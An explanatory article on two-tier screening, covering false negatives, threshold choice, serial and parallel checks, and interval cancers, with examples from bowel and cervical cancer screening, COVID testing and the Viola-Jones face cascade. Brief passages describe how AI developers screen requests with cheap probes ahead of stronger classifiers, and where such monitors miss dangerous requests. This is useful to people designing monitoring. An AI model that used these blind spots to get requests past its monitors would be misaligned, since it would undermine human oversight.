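# Two-tier screening: dangerous cases cleared by the cheap first check

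## What is two-tier screening?

Two-tier screening is a method for finding a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. A fast, cheap check (the first stage) covers every case. A slower, more expensive check (deep review) covers only the cases that the first stage flags. Health services screen for cancer this way. Emergency departments use versions of the method to find urgent patients, banks to find suspicious payments, and AI developers to find dangerous requests.

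Bowel cancer screening in England is an example. Every two years the health service posts a home test kit to people from their fifties up to the age of 74. They return a small stool sample, and a laboratory measures the blood in it, because cancers and polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) sometimes bleed. According to NHS England's *Your guide to NHS bowel cancer screening*, 97 to 98 people in every 100 are then told that they need no further tests for now. The other 2 or 3 have blood at or above a set level in their sample, and the service offers them an appointment to discuss a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the bowel with a camera.

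People whose result is below the set level get no further test until their next kit arrives. The official flowchart, *Bowel cancer screening*, updated in March 2026, gives this instruction: "Return the individual to routine recall. End of pathway." If a cancer was not bleeding when the person took the sample, the programme does not look for it again for two years.

### Why use two stages

A colonoscopy takes up a specialist's time and, rarely, damages the bowel. Thorough tests usually have drawbacks like these. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, writes that a screening test is typically cheaper, quicker, less invasive and less dangerous than the diagnostic test that settles the question.

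The rarity of the condition matters as much as cost. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) points out that most people who take part in screening do not have cancer. A harmful test given to everyone would therefore mostly harm people who could gain nothing from it.

Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated how many laboratory tests two-tier screening saves for COVID-19. The first check was a rapid antigen test with a result in 30 minutes, and the deep review was a laboratory PCR test that takes about a day. With 50 infected people in a population of 100,000, sending only the antigen positives on to PCR required 3,034 PCR tests, about 3% of the 100,000 needed to test everyone. Nearly all of those 3,034 people were uninfected. With 20,000 infected people, the same rule required 16,400 PCR tests, so the saving shrinks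 as dangerous cases become more common.

### The basic terms

The first stage either escalates a case, which means sending it to deep review, or clears it, which means letting it through without deep review. The people running an ordinary screening programme learn the truth about escalated cases but very little about cleared ones, so they cannot fill in a complete table of the programme's results.

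Imperiale (2024), in a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, could fill one in. The trial recruited people aged 40 or over who had no symptoms and were already due for a screening colonoscopy, and it collected a stool sample from each of them beforehand. All 20,176 people in the analysis therefore had both tests, and the doctors who performed the colonoscopies did not know the stool results. These are the counts for the standard stool test, which looks for blood as the English one does:

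| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test flags | 66 | 1,437 | 1,503 |
| Stool test clears | 32 | 18,641 | 18,673 |
| Total | 98 | 20,078 | 20,176 |

The 32 people in the second row who had cancer are misses, or false negatives, which are dangerous cases that a check passes as safe. The 1,437 people in the first row who did not have cancer are false alarms, or false positives, which are harmless cases that a check flags as dangerous. Whether a case counts as harmless depends on the check's target. Here the target is cancer alone, so the false alarms include 500 people with advanced precancerous growths that a doctor would want to find.

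The other basic measures come from dividing one count by another:

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are dangerous: 98 of 20,176, or 0.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a check flags: 66 of 98, or 67.3%. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall. The miss rate is the remainder, 32.7%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a check clears: 18,641 of 20,078, or 92.8%.
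- The escalation rate is the share of all cases that go to deep review. If only the people with a positive stool test had gone on to colonoscopy, it would have been 1,503 of 20,176, or 7.4%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are in fact harmless: 18,641 of 18,673, or 99.8%.

Trevethan warns that readers often confuse sensitivity with the predictive values, which can hide how many cancers a test misses. The test in the table had a negative predictive value of 99.8% but missed a third of the cancers. A person with a negative result can work out from the predictive value their chance of having cancer anyway, which was about 1 in 580. Someone judging the programme needs its sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds.

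A high negative predictive value is easy to get when dangerous cases are rare. Clearing all 20,176 people without testing them would have given a value of 99.5%. The value also changes with prevalence, even when the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 5% of the people had had cancer, it would have been about 98.2%, and roughly 1 in 55 cleared people would have had the disease.

The 32 misses are known only because everyone had a colonoscopy. If the trial had examined only people with a positive stool test, it would have found 66 cancers, all of them flagged, and a naive calculation would have put sensitivity at 100%. This error, called verification bias, arises when only flagged cases are checked for the truth. The trial's own sensitivity figure is also imprecise because it is based on 98 cancers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The trial's sponsor, Exact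 Sciences, was developing a competing stool test.

### Moving the threshold

Most first stages give each case a score and escalate those that score above a threshold. In the trial, the threshold was 20 micrograms of blood per gram of stool. Lowering it catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people.

Imperiale calculated how a lower threshold would have changed the results for the same 20,176 people. At the original threshold, the test flagged 5.2% of those with neither cancer nor an advanced precancerous growth. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 9.4% of them would have raised sensitivity for cancer from 67.3% to 75.5%, cutting missed cancers from 32 to 24.

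The same percentages imply that lowering the threshold would raise the number of people flagged from 1,503 to about 2,440. At the original threshold, colonoscopy would find one cancer for every 23 people examined. The roughly 940 extra examinations would find 8 more cancers, or one for every 118 people, along with about 180 more people with advanced growths. Each further reduction in the threshold tends to require more examinations per cancer found, because the easily detected cancers are already above it.

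Changing a test's threshold can reduce missed cases only by adding false alarms, or the reverse, so reducing both requires a better test. The competing test looks for altered DNA as well as blood. With both tests flagging 9.4% of people without cancer or advanced growths, it missed 6 cancers, while the blood test would have missed 24.

The threshold for escalation is a policy choice that varies by country. England escalated people at 120 micrograms per gram until 2026, when it began moving to 80, the level already used in Scotland and Wales. Gunn (2026), in *NHS increasing bowel cancer screening sensitivity in England*, reports that the health service estimates it will find about 600 more cancers early each year as a result. To make this possible, the service expects to offer 35% more screening colonoscopies by 2028.

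### Serial screening and parallel checking

The English programme is serial. The second check runs only if the first is positive, so a negative result on the first check is enough to clear a case. In parallel checking, a case is cleared only if every check is negative.

Pokharel and colleagues worked out both rules for the same pair of COVID-19 tests. They assumed that the antigen test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, and that PCR has 90% and 98%. For 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 are infected, the results are as follows:

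| | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the pair | 63% | 97% |
| Specificity of the pair | 99.94% | 95.06% |
| Infections missed | 7,400 | 600 |
| False alarms | 48 | 3,952 |
| PCR tests needed | 16,400 | at least 83,600 |

With the same tests, the serial rule misses twelve times as many infections as the parallel rule, but it produces very few false alarms and requires about a fifth of the laboratory work.

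Despite their names, the serial and parallel rules differ in whether a single negative is enough to clear someone, not in when the tests are run. A clinic that ran both tests at once but still required two positives would get the results in the serial column. If it instead ran PCR afterwards on only the antigen negatives, it would get the results in the parallel column. The order of the tests does not affect accuracy either, as PCR followed by the antigen test would also find 63% of infections. The cheap test goes first because everybody has to take the first test.

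These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. Real checks may have a shared blind spot, a kind of case that both tend to miss. In that case, the second check catches fewer of the cases the first one missed, and parallel checking finds less than the 97% in the table.

### Why the two first-stage errors differ

In a serial system, deep review receives only the cases that the first stage flags, so it can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses.

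In the COVID-19 example, the antigen test wrongly flags 2,400 uninfected people, and PCR clears all but 48 of them. The antigen test also wrongly clears 6,000 infected people, and these errors go uncorrected because none of those people takes a PCR test. PCR then misses another 1,400 of the infected people it does test. The system miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that the two stages together fail to catch, is therefore 37%, with 30 percentage points coming from the first stage. Even a perfect PCR test would only reduce it to 30%.

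The standard formulas have the same asymmetry built in. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on testing for neglected tropical diseases, sets them out for a first test A and a second test B:

sensitivity of the pair = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B

specificity of the pair = specificity of A + (1 − specificity of A) × specificity of B

The second formula adds the harmless cases that A clears to those that A flags by mistake and B then corrects. The first formula has no sum, so B can only keep or lose the cases that A passes on.

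False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. A false alarm leaves a record that a programme can count, such as a colonoscopy report showing no cancer, while a miss looks the same on file as a correct clearance.

The asymmetry is sometimes reason enough to drop the first stage. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a detector that needs less compute as a filter in front of a better one, in a system that looks for pop-ups and banners covering web pages. On 2,364 pages, a threshold that halved the better detector's work filtered out roughly a third of the real overlays. The paper recommends running the better detector on every page where a missed overlay would corrupt later work unnoticed, and using two tiers only at peak load.

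Where a first stage is worth having, a low threshold is generally better, because an extra false alarm adds one more deep review, while an extra miss lets a dangerous case through. How low the threshold should be depends on the cost and availability of deep review and on how much harm a miss does.

AI developers use the same design to catch dangerous requests to their models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which an activation probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states and requires almost no extra computation. OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra places a fast topic classifier ahead of a slower reasoning model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) examines a similar pairing at Google.

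## How far do first-stage misses limit the whole system?

The earlier formula for a pair of tests multiplies their overall sensitivities, which is correct only when their errors are independent. The product rule is more general:

system sensitivity = first-stage sensitivity × sensitivity of deep review on the dangerous cases that reach it

The chance that the whole system catches a dangerous case is the chance that the first stage escalates it multiplied by the chance that deep review then recognises it. This rule holds exactly, whether or not the two stages' errors are independent, because the second chance is calculated only from the dangerous cases that reach deep review.

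The second factor cannot exceed 100%, so the system's sensitivity cannot exceed the first stage's. First-stage sensitivity is therefore a ceiling.

### A million cases

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. The first stage escalates 5% of all cases, and 90 of the dangerous ones are among them. Deep review recognises 95% of the dangerous cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, the results are as follows:

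| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| First stage clears | 10 | 949,990 | 950,000 |
| First stage escalates | 90 | 49,910 | 50,000 |
| Deep review passes as safe | 4.5 | 49,411 | about 49,415 |
| Deep review flags | 85.5 | 499 | about 585 |

The system catches 85.5 of the 100 dangerous cases. The first stage misses 10, and deep review misses another 4.5. Even a perfect deep review would add only those 4.5, for a total of 90, because the 10 cases missed by the first stage never reach it.

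Halving deep review's miss rate, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise the share of dangerous cases caught to 87.75%. Halving the first stage's miss rate instead, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to 90.25% if deep review did equally well on the extra cases. That is slightly more than the 90% that a perfect deep review could catch with the original first stage.

Raising sensitivity by one percentage point has about the same effect at either stage, though. For every 100 dangerous cases, it catches 0.95 more at the first stage or 0.90 more at deep review. The first stage matters more in this example because it has ten points left to gain and deep review has five.

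Deep review still cuts false alarms from 49,910 to 499. About one in seven final flags is a dangerous case, compared with one in 556 escalated cases.

### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

In this example, 10 of the 950,000 cleared cases are dangerous. The negative predictive value is therefore 99.999%, which looks excellent. But clearing all 1,000,000 cases unread would score 99.99%. The bowel cancer trial had the same problem on a smaller scale. Here is how several possible first stages would score on the same million cases:

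| First stage | Dangerous cases escalated | Dangerous cases cleared | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 0 | 100 | 99.990% |
| Escalates 5% at random | 5 | 95 | 99.990% |
| Escalates 5%, including half the dangerous cases | 50 | 50 | 99.995% |
| The first stage in the example | 90 | 10 | 99.999% |
| Escalates 5%, including every dangerous case | 100 | 0 | 100% |

*Flow Cytometric Analyses of Lymphocyte Markers in Immune Oncology*, a guide to validating laboratory tests, gives the right threshold for a useful test, which is a negative predictive value (the share of cleared cases that are safe) above 100% minus the prevalence. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold is 99.99%, so a useless check and a perfect one differ by only one hundredth of a percentage point.

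Anyone who knows the prevalence can convert the figure back into a miss rate:

first-stage miss rate = (1 − negative predictive value) × (1 − escalation rate) ÷ prevalence

In the example, the first stage misses 10/950,000 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or 10%, of the dangerous cases. But the operators of a real system seldom know the prevalence, because it includes the missed cases.

The same effect appears in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, where an AI system found only 33.3% of lung nodules but had a negative predictive value of 98.9%. Because 2.55% of patients had nodules, declaring every patient free of them would have given a negative predictive value of about 97.5%.

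*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to past breast screening results, with a total close to the million cases above. The examinations included 7,789 cancers. If the system had cleared the half of the examinations with the lowest scores, it would have cleared 363 cancers, which implies a negative predictive value of about 99.93%. Clearing the lowest 90% would have cleared 1,539 cancers, or 19.8% of the total, which implies a value of about 99.83%. The number of missed cancers more than quadruples, while the negative predictive value falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

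Rounding can hide an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two releases of one product. The older release gave low scores to 93 examinations with cancer and the newer one to 77, but both had a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is even less useful because it counts false alarms and misses equally. Clearing the million cases unread makes 100 errors, which is 99.99% accuracy. The two-stage system makes about 514 errors, 499 false alarms and 14.5 misses, which is 99.95% accuracy.

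Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. Most of the correct forecasts were forecasts of no tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how critics found fault with his scoring method within six months. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, rescores the forecasts at 52% on a measure that comes close to sensitivity when events are rare.

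### When both stages miss the same cases

A covariance term, c, describes how strongly the two stages' errors go together. Let a be the first stage's sensitivity, and let b be the sensitivity that deep review would have if it examined every dangerous case. The dangerous cases then divide into four groups:

- both stages catch: ab + c
- only the first stage catches: a(1 − b) − c
- only deep review catches: (1 − a)b − c
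- neither catches: (1 − a)(1 − b) + c

If the errors are independent, c is zero. If both stages tend to miss the same cases, c is positive and can be at most min(a, b) − ab, where min(a, b) is the smaller of the two sensitivities.

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, consider positive values the usual case in practice. They explain that when a laboratory looks for parasites in a stool sample under a microscope, a heavy infection is easier to spot than a light one. If a second test also works better on heavy infections, both tests will tend to miss the light ones.

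A serial system catches only the first group, so its sensitivity is ab + c. A parallel system, in which either stage may raise the alarm, catches everyone except the last group, so its sensitivity is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) − c. The same covariance therefore raises one figure and lowers the other. With 100 dangerous cases, a first stage at 90% and a deep review that would catch 95% of all 100, the results are:

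| Covariance c | Serial system catches | Parallel system catches | Deep review's sensitivity on escalated cases | Deep review's sensitivity on cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 85.5 | 99.5 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 88.5 | 96.5 | 98.3% | 65% |
| 0.045 (the maximum) | 90 | 95 | 100% | 50% |

When the two checks share a blind spot, the serial system's catch moves closer to its ceiling, because the first check has already cleared the cases that deep review would miss. The ceiling stays at 90. In the parallel system, misses rise from 0.5 to 5 because the second check is weak on the cases the first check misses.

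The last two columns show why it matters which cases a developer uses to measure deep review. In the million-case example, the 95% was measured only on escalated cases. The serial catch is therefore 85.5 whatever the covariance, but the 95% doesn't measure how deep review would perform on the 10 dangerous cases that the first stage clears. It would recognise 9.5 of them if the two stages' errors were independent, but might recognise only 4 if the stages shared a blind spot.

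In that second situation, halving the first stage's misses would add about 2 catches instead of 4.75, assuming the newly escalated cases are typical of the 10. An audit that ran deep review on every cleared case would also find only 4 of the 10 misses.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with patients in Oxford who had symptoms and took the same stool test twice. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting a positive on either test should have raised sensitivity to 99%. The second test also missed the remaining cancer, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, while the repeat added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to establish how large the effect is.

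Some pairs of tests have a negative covariance. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test for the COVID-19 virus and an antibody test. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, by which time the infection may have cleared and the PCR test will probably be negative. Requiring both tests to be positive would miss many people whom one test alone would find. For such a pair, it works much better to count a positive result on either test.

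The same algebra applies to false alarms. In *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out that specificity falls in a serial system when two tests tend to flag the same harmless cases. In the million-case example, deep review produced 499 false alarms because it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless cases it received. If the 1% were instead its error rate across all harmless cases, and the first stage escalated every case that deep review would wrongly flag, deep review would produce 9,999 false alarms, about twenty times as many.

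### A cascade of 38 stages

Losses grow quickly when a system has more than two stages. The best-known early example of such a system in computing is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), which was a cascade of 38 stages. The detector looked for faces in small windows at every position and many sizes across a photograph. Almost none of the windows contained a face. Each stage compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and the detector discarded any window that failed a stage.

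The design saved a lot of computation. A test set of 130 photographs with 507 faces produced about 75 million windows. The full cascade contained more than 6,000 brightness comparisons, called features, but it used an average of only 10 per window. It could process 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

The journal version, Viola and Jones's *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), sets out the product rule for any number of stages. The share of faces that the cascade detects is d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ, where each d is the share of faces that a stage keeps out of those that reach it. The table applies the formula to cascades in which every stage keeps the same share:

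| Faces each stage keeps | After 2 stages | After 10 stages | After 38 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

To keep 90% of faces through 38 stages, each stage must keep about 99.7% on average. False-alarm rates also multiply across stages, so ten stages that each let through 30% of the non-faces they receive will together let through about 6 in a million. A stage can therefore let through many non-faces, but it must keep nearly every face.

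Viola and Jones judged an early filter mainly by its miss rate. They lowered the threshold of a two-feature first stage until it kept every face in a validation set, accepting that it would also pass 40% of the non-faces. They note in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that machine-learning algorithms typically aim for low overall error rather than extremely high detection rates.

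They also reached this limit in their tests. Loosening the last stage let the detector find more faces, but only until the cascade performed as if that stage were absent. To find more, they had to loosen the stage before it. The detector found 76.1% of the faces when they allowed 10 false detections across the test set, 93.9% when they allowed 167, and 94.1%, or one more face, when they allowed 422.

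The non-faces that reached later stages were harder to reject than those at earlier ones because they already looked somewhat like faces. The stages also shared weaknesses. Viola and Jones had trained them all on upright faces seen from the front, and the detector usually failed when something covered the eyes. A majority vote among three similar detectors helped less than it might have because their errors were correlated. Voting raised the detection rate from 76.1% to 81.1% at 10 false detections, but made almost no difference at 167 false detections.

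The cascade was nevertheless good enough for everyday use. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it ran live on digital cameras in the 2000s, and the software library OpenCV still includes it.

### When deep review loses more

The system can't catch more dangerous cases than the first stage flags, but deep review can miss more of them than the first stage does. If a is first-stage sensitivity and s is the sensitivity of deep review on the dangerous cases it receives, the first stage misses 1 − a of all dangerous cases and deep review misses a(1 − s). Deep review misses more when its miss rate, 1 − s, is greater than (1 − a)/a.

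If the first stage catches 90 of every 100 dangerous cases, the two stages miss the same number when deep review misses 10 of the 90 it receives, or 11.1%. In the million-case example, deep review misses only 5% of the dangerous cases it receives, so the first stage misses more.

Suppose the first stage catches 98 of 100 dangerous cases and deep review recognises 80% of those. The system then catches 78.4 cases, missing 2 at the first stage and 19.6 at deep review. Lowering the first-stage threshold would achieve very little, because even a perfect first stage would raise the total only to 80. A perfect deep review would raise it to 98.

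A check that uses more compute can miss more dangerous cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the large model Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of short cyberattack requests, while a probe that uses less compute missed 8.6%.

The same paper describes a design that limits how many dangerous cases deep review can miss by giving the first stage two thresholds. The system clears cases with low scores, sends those in the middle to deep review and flags those with high scores outright. If 40 of the 98 dangerous cases scored above the upper threshold, and deep review still recognised 80% of the other 58, the system would catch 86.4 instead of 78.4. It could still catch no more than 98, and deep review could no longer correct false alarms among the high-scoring cases.

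## What has cancer screening learned about cleared cases?

Screening programmes do no further tests on the people they clear, but they learn about some missed cancers later, when patients develop symptoms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the date the next screen is due. To count interval cancers, a programme matches its list of screened people against a cancer registry, a database meant to record every cancer in a region or country.

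*Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* covers bowel screening tests in one Scottish region from November 2017 to October 2021. Doctors diagnosed 546 bowel cancers within two years of a screening test. The stool test had flagged 289 of these patients and cleared the other 257. The programme's colonoscopy records alone would have shown only the 289.

### Why interval cancers are an imperfect count

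Some interval cancers had not yet started when the person was screened. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the screening mammograms (breast X-rays) of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases. In the other 37 (31%), they saw something that the original readers may have missed. The 82 include both tumours that started after the mammogram and tumours that were present but invisible on it, and re-reading the images cannot show which are which.

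The count also leaves out some real misses. A slow-growing tumour missed by one test may cause no symptoms before the next test finds it, and the programme then counts it as a success.

This can make a test look better than it is. The Dutch bowel programme sends people for colonoscopy at 47 micrograms of blood per gram of stool, and its interval cancers imply that the test found 84.4% of cancers in the first round. In Imperiale's trial, where everyone had a colonoscopy, a stool test with a threshold of 20 found only 67.3%, although a lower threshold should catch more. Differences between the two populations may explain part of the gap. But colonoscopy also finds tumours that would not have caused symptoms within two years, and the Dutch figure leaves out any of these that the test missed.

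The Dutch study, *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, calculates sensitivity in two ways. The detection method divides the number of cancers found by screening by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. The proportional incidence method compares the number of interval cancers with the number of cancers expected without screening.

| | First round | Second round |
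|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 10,000 participants | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Sensitivity, detection method | 84.4% | 73.5% |
| Sensitivity, proportional incidence method | 76.4% | 79.1% |

The detection method makes the test seem much worse in the second round than in the first, even though interval cancers became slightly rarer. The percentages imply that screening found 5.4 cancers for every interval cancer in the first round and 2.8 in the second. The ratio probably fell because the first round of a new programme finds a backlog of tumours that have been growing for years. The proportional incidence method avoids this problem but depends on an estimate of how many cancers would have occurred without screening. Neither method corrects for silent cancers among people whose negative result nobody verified.

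### Stool-test thresholds

All these bowel programmes use the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), in which antibodies bind to haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red.

England's threshold was 120 micrograms per gram in 2023–24, when 4,710,330 people took the test. According to the RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, the programme called back 83,112 of them, or 1.76%, and found 5,320 cancers. The table compares these results with those at lower thresholds.

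| Programme or study | Threshold (micrograms per gram) | Results |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2023–24 | 120 | 1.76% of people flagged; one cancer found for every 16 flagged |
| Scotland, one region | 80 | 52.9% of known cancers flagged; 89 interval cancers for every 100 flagged |
| Netherlands, first round | 47 | 84.4% of known cancers flagged; 18 interval cancers for every 100 flagged |
| Netherlands, second round | 47 | 73.5% of known cancers flagged; 36 interval cancers for every 100 flagged |
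| Imperiale's trial | 20 | 7.4% of people flagged; 67.3% of cancers flagged, with colonoscopy for everyone |

The gap between Scotland and the Netherlands is too large for the threshold alone to explain. Scotland had already been screening with an older chemical test for blood, so some of its backlog of undetected cancers had been found before FIT was introduced. *Interval cancers in a national colorectal screening programme* (Clark, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compares the two tests.

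A cleaner comparison applies several thresholds to the same people. *Faecal haemoglobin concentration thresholds for reassurance and urgent investigation for colorectal cancer* does this for about 5,400 patients who had gone to their family doctor with symptoms, 105 of whom had bowel cancer:

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Cancers missed, of 105 | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% | 3 | 99.9% |
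| 10 | 21.9% | 14 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 18 | 99.6% |
| 50 | 12.0% | 27 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 32 | 99.3% |
| 150 | 7.8% | 38 | 99.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 would flag 145 more patients and catch 5 more cancers, or one for every 29 extra patients flagged. Lowering it from 10 to 2 would flag 1,590 more patients and catch 11 more cancers, or one for every 145. Cancer was far more common among these patients than among people invited for screening, so a screening programme would have to examine more people to find each extra cancer.

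Countries have often chosen their threshold based on how many colonoscopies they can provide. The Dutch programme started in 2014 with a threshold of 15 and raised it to 47 within months, because the test was flagging more people than the clinics could examine.

England has been slow to adopt a more sensitive bowel screening test. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports that the committee recommended one in 2018. The health service began lowering the FIT threshold to 80 only in February 2026, after a pilot at eight local services. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *FIT threshold triggering bowel cancer investigation to be lowered* gives March 2028 as the completion date.

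According to Bowel Cancer UK's *NHS to increase sensitivity of bowel cancer screening in England* (2026), the 600 or so extra cancers that the health service expects to find early each year would be an increase of around 11%, and the change should also identify 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps. If callbacks rose by 35%, in line with the planned increase in colonoscopies, about 29,000 more people a year would need an appointment. That would be one extra cancer for every 48 additional people called back, compared with one for every 16 people called back at the old threshold.

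A programme that cannot lower its threshold can still use the readings of the people it clears. In the Dutch study, people with readings just below the threshold, between 40 and 47, were more likely to develop an interval cancer than people with lower readings. A programme could invite those just below the threshold back sooner without adding colonoscopies in the current round.

### Why cervical screening changed its first test

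Cervical screening aims to find abnormal cells before they become cancer. For decades the first test was cytology, also called a smear or Pap test, in which laboratory staff look for abnormal cells under a microscope. Many programmes now start with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers.

*Scoping Inquiry into the CervicalCheck Screening Programme* (Scally, 2018) quotes a research review that compares cytology with HPV testing. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 20 have precancerous changes. Cytology misses 5 of them and HPV testing misses 2. The two tests give similar numbers of false alarms, 95 for cytology and 99 for HPV testing.

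Finding more precancers matters only if it prevents cancers. Ronco, Dillner and colleagues tested this in *Efficacy of HPV-based screening for prevention of invasive cervical cancer* (2014) by pooling four randomised trials from Sweden, the Netherlands, England and Italy. The trials assigned 176,464 women to screening by either HPV testing or cytology. Over a median follow-up of 6.5 years, doctors diagnosed 107 invasive cancers across both groups, and the rate was 40% lower in the HPV group.

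The difference was larger among women whose first test was negative, where the HPV group had 70% fewer cancers (95% confidence interval 40% to 85%). The table gives the number of cancers per 100,000 women in this group:

| Time since the negative test | After negative cytology | After a negative HPV test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| 5.5 years | 36.0 | 8.7 |

A woman was less likely to have developed cancer five and a half years after a negative HPV test than three and a half years after negative cytology. A better first test allows longer gaps between screenings, so women under 50 in England with a negative HPV test wait five years for their next invitation instead of three (*Extended Screening Interval Clinical Pathway protocol*, 2025).

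Most women with HPV do not have precancer, so programmes still need a second check to decide who goes to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. In the Italian trial, most HPV-positive women went straight to colposcopy, and 5% of women in the HPV group had a biopsy, compared with 2% in the cytology group. The other three trials used cytology as the second check, and their biopsy rates were almost the same in both groups.

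Under a strict serial rule, only women who were positive on both tests would have gone to colposcopy. The two tests together could then have found at most the 15 precancers in 20 that cytology finds alone, so the benefit of using the better test first would have been lost. The trials avoided this by recalling women with HPV but normal cytology for another HPV test and sending those who still had the virus to colposcopy.

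Some women were still missed at this stage. In the HPV group, doctors diagnosed 19 cancers more than two and a half years after the women joined. The first stage had flagged eleven of these women as HPV-positive, but ten of the eleven had no biopsy in the first two and a half years.

### The CervicalCheck affair

Ireland's cervical screening programme, CervicalCheck, began in 2008 with cytology as its first test. When a screened woman developed cancer, the programme could have a laboratory re-read her old slides. Scally, a public health doctor appointed by the Irish government to investigate the programme, found that staff had learned of 1,067 cancers by March 2015 and selected 300 for review. Results were available for 190 of the women whose slides needed re-reading. For 120 of them, the new reading would have led to a colposcopy.

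Most of the women did not hear about this. CervicalCheck wrote to the hospital doctors of 204 women and let the doctors decide whether to tell them. The doctors told 43 women or their relatives. In the other 161 cases, the medical notes gave a reason for not doing so only 13 times. The affair became public in April 2018 through Vicky Phelan's court case. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the programme had wrongly given her the all-clear on a smear in 2011 and that doctors diagnosed her cancer three years later.

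The programme also lacked a full count of its interval cancers. In October 2014 it knew of about 900 cervical cancers, while the national cancer registry knew of about 1,200. The registry did not pass on details of individual cases until the health minister asked for them in May 2018. The two bodies discussed interval breast cancers at their meetings, but Scally found no sign in the records that they had analysed interval cervical cancers.

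Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then led a larger review. According to the Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review*, the reviewers disagreed with the original reading for 308 of 1,034 women who had developed cancer. They judged that 159 of these women had missed a chance to have their cancer prevented or diagnosed earlier. The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review* reports that 12 of them had died.

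The reviewers considered these results to be in line with an earlier English audit. A ministerial statement in the Oireachtas (2019), Ireland's parliament, gives the figures for slides that laboratories had first called negative:

| Result on re-reading | Ireland | England |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 55.1% | 51% |
| Low-grade abnormality | almost 15% | around 20% |
| High-grade abnormality | 30% | just under 20% |

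The overall rate of disagreement was similar in the two reviews, but the share of negative slides that reviewers moved to high grade was about 50% higher in Ireland. The phrase "close resemblance" in the statement obscures this difference. The reviews used different reviewers and different groups of women, so the difference does not prove that Irish laboratories were worse.

Re-reading is also an unreliable measure of error. The reviewers knew that nearly all the women had gone on to develop cancer, and Scally notes that this knowledge makes people more likely to report abnormalities. When pathologists met in 2017 to review 24 cases from the first audit, they disagreed with the audit's final verdict in 11.

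These percentages also don't give the programme's miss rate, because the reviews covered women who developed cancer and left out the many whose abnormal smears led to treatment in time. The reviews did establish that some of the missed abnormalities were visible on slides the programme had kept.

Ireland made HPV testing its first cervical screening test in March 2020. The Irish health service (HSE) has since set up a process that lets women with cervical cancer request a review, with full disclosure of the findings.

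### AI in breast screening

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which takes a lot of specialist time. AI can reduce this work by sorting the images to decide how many radiologists read each one. It can also clear low-risk images on its own, and only this second use produces cleared cases that no human has checked.

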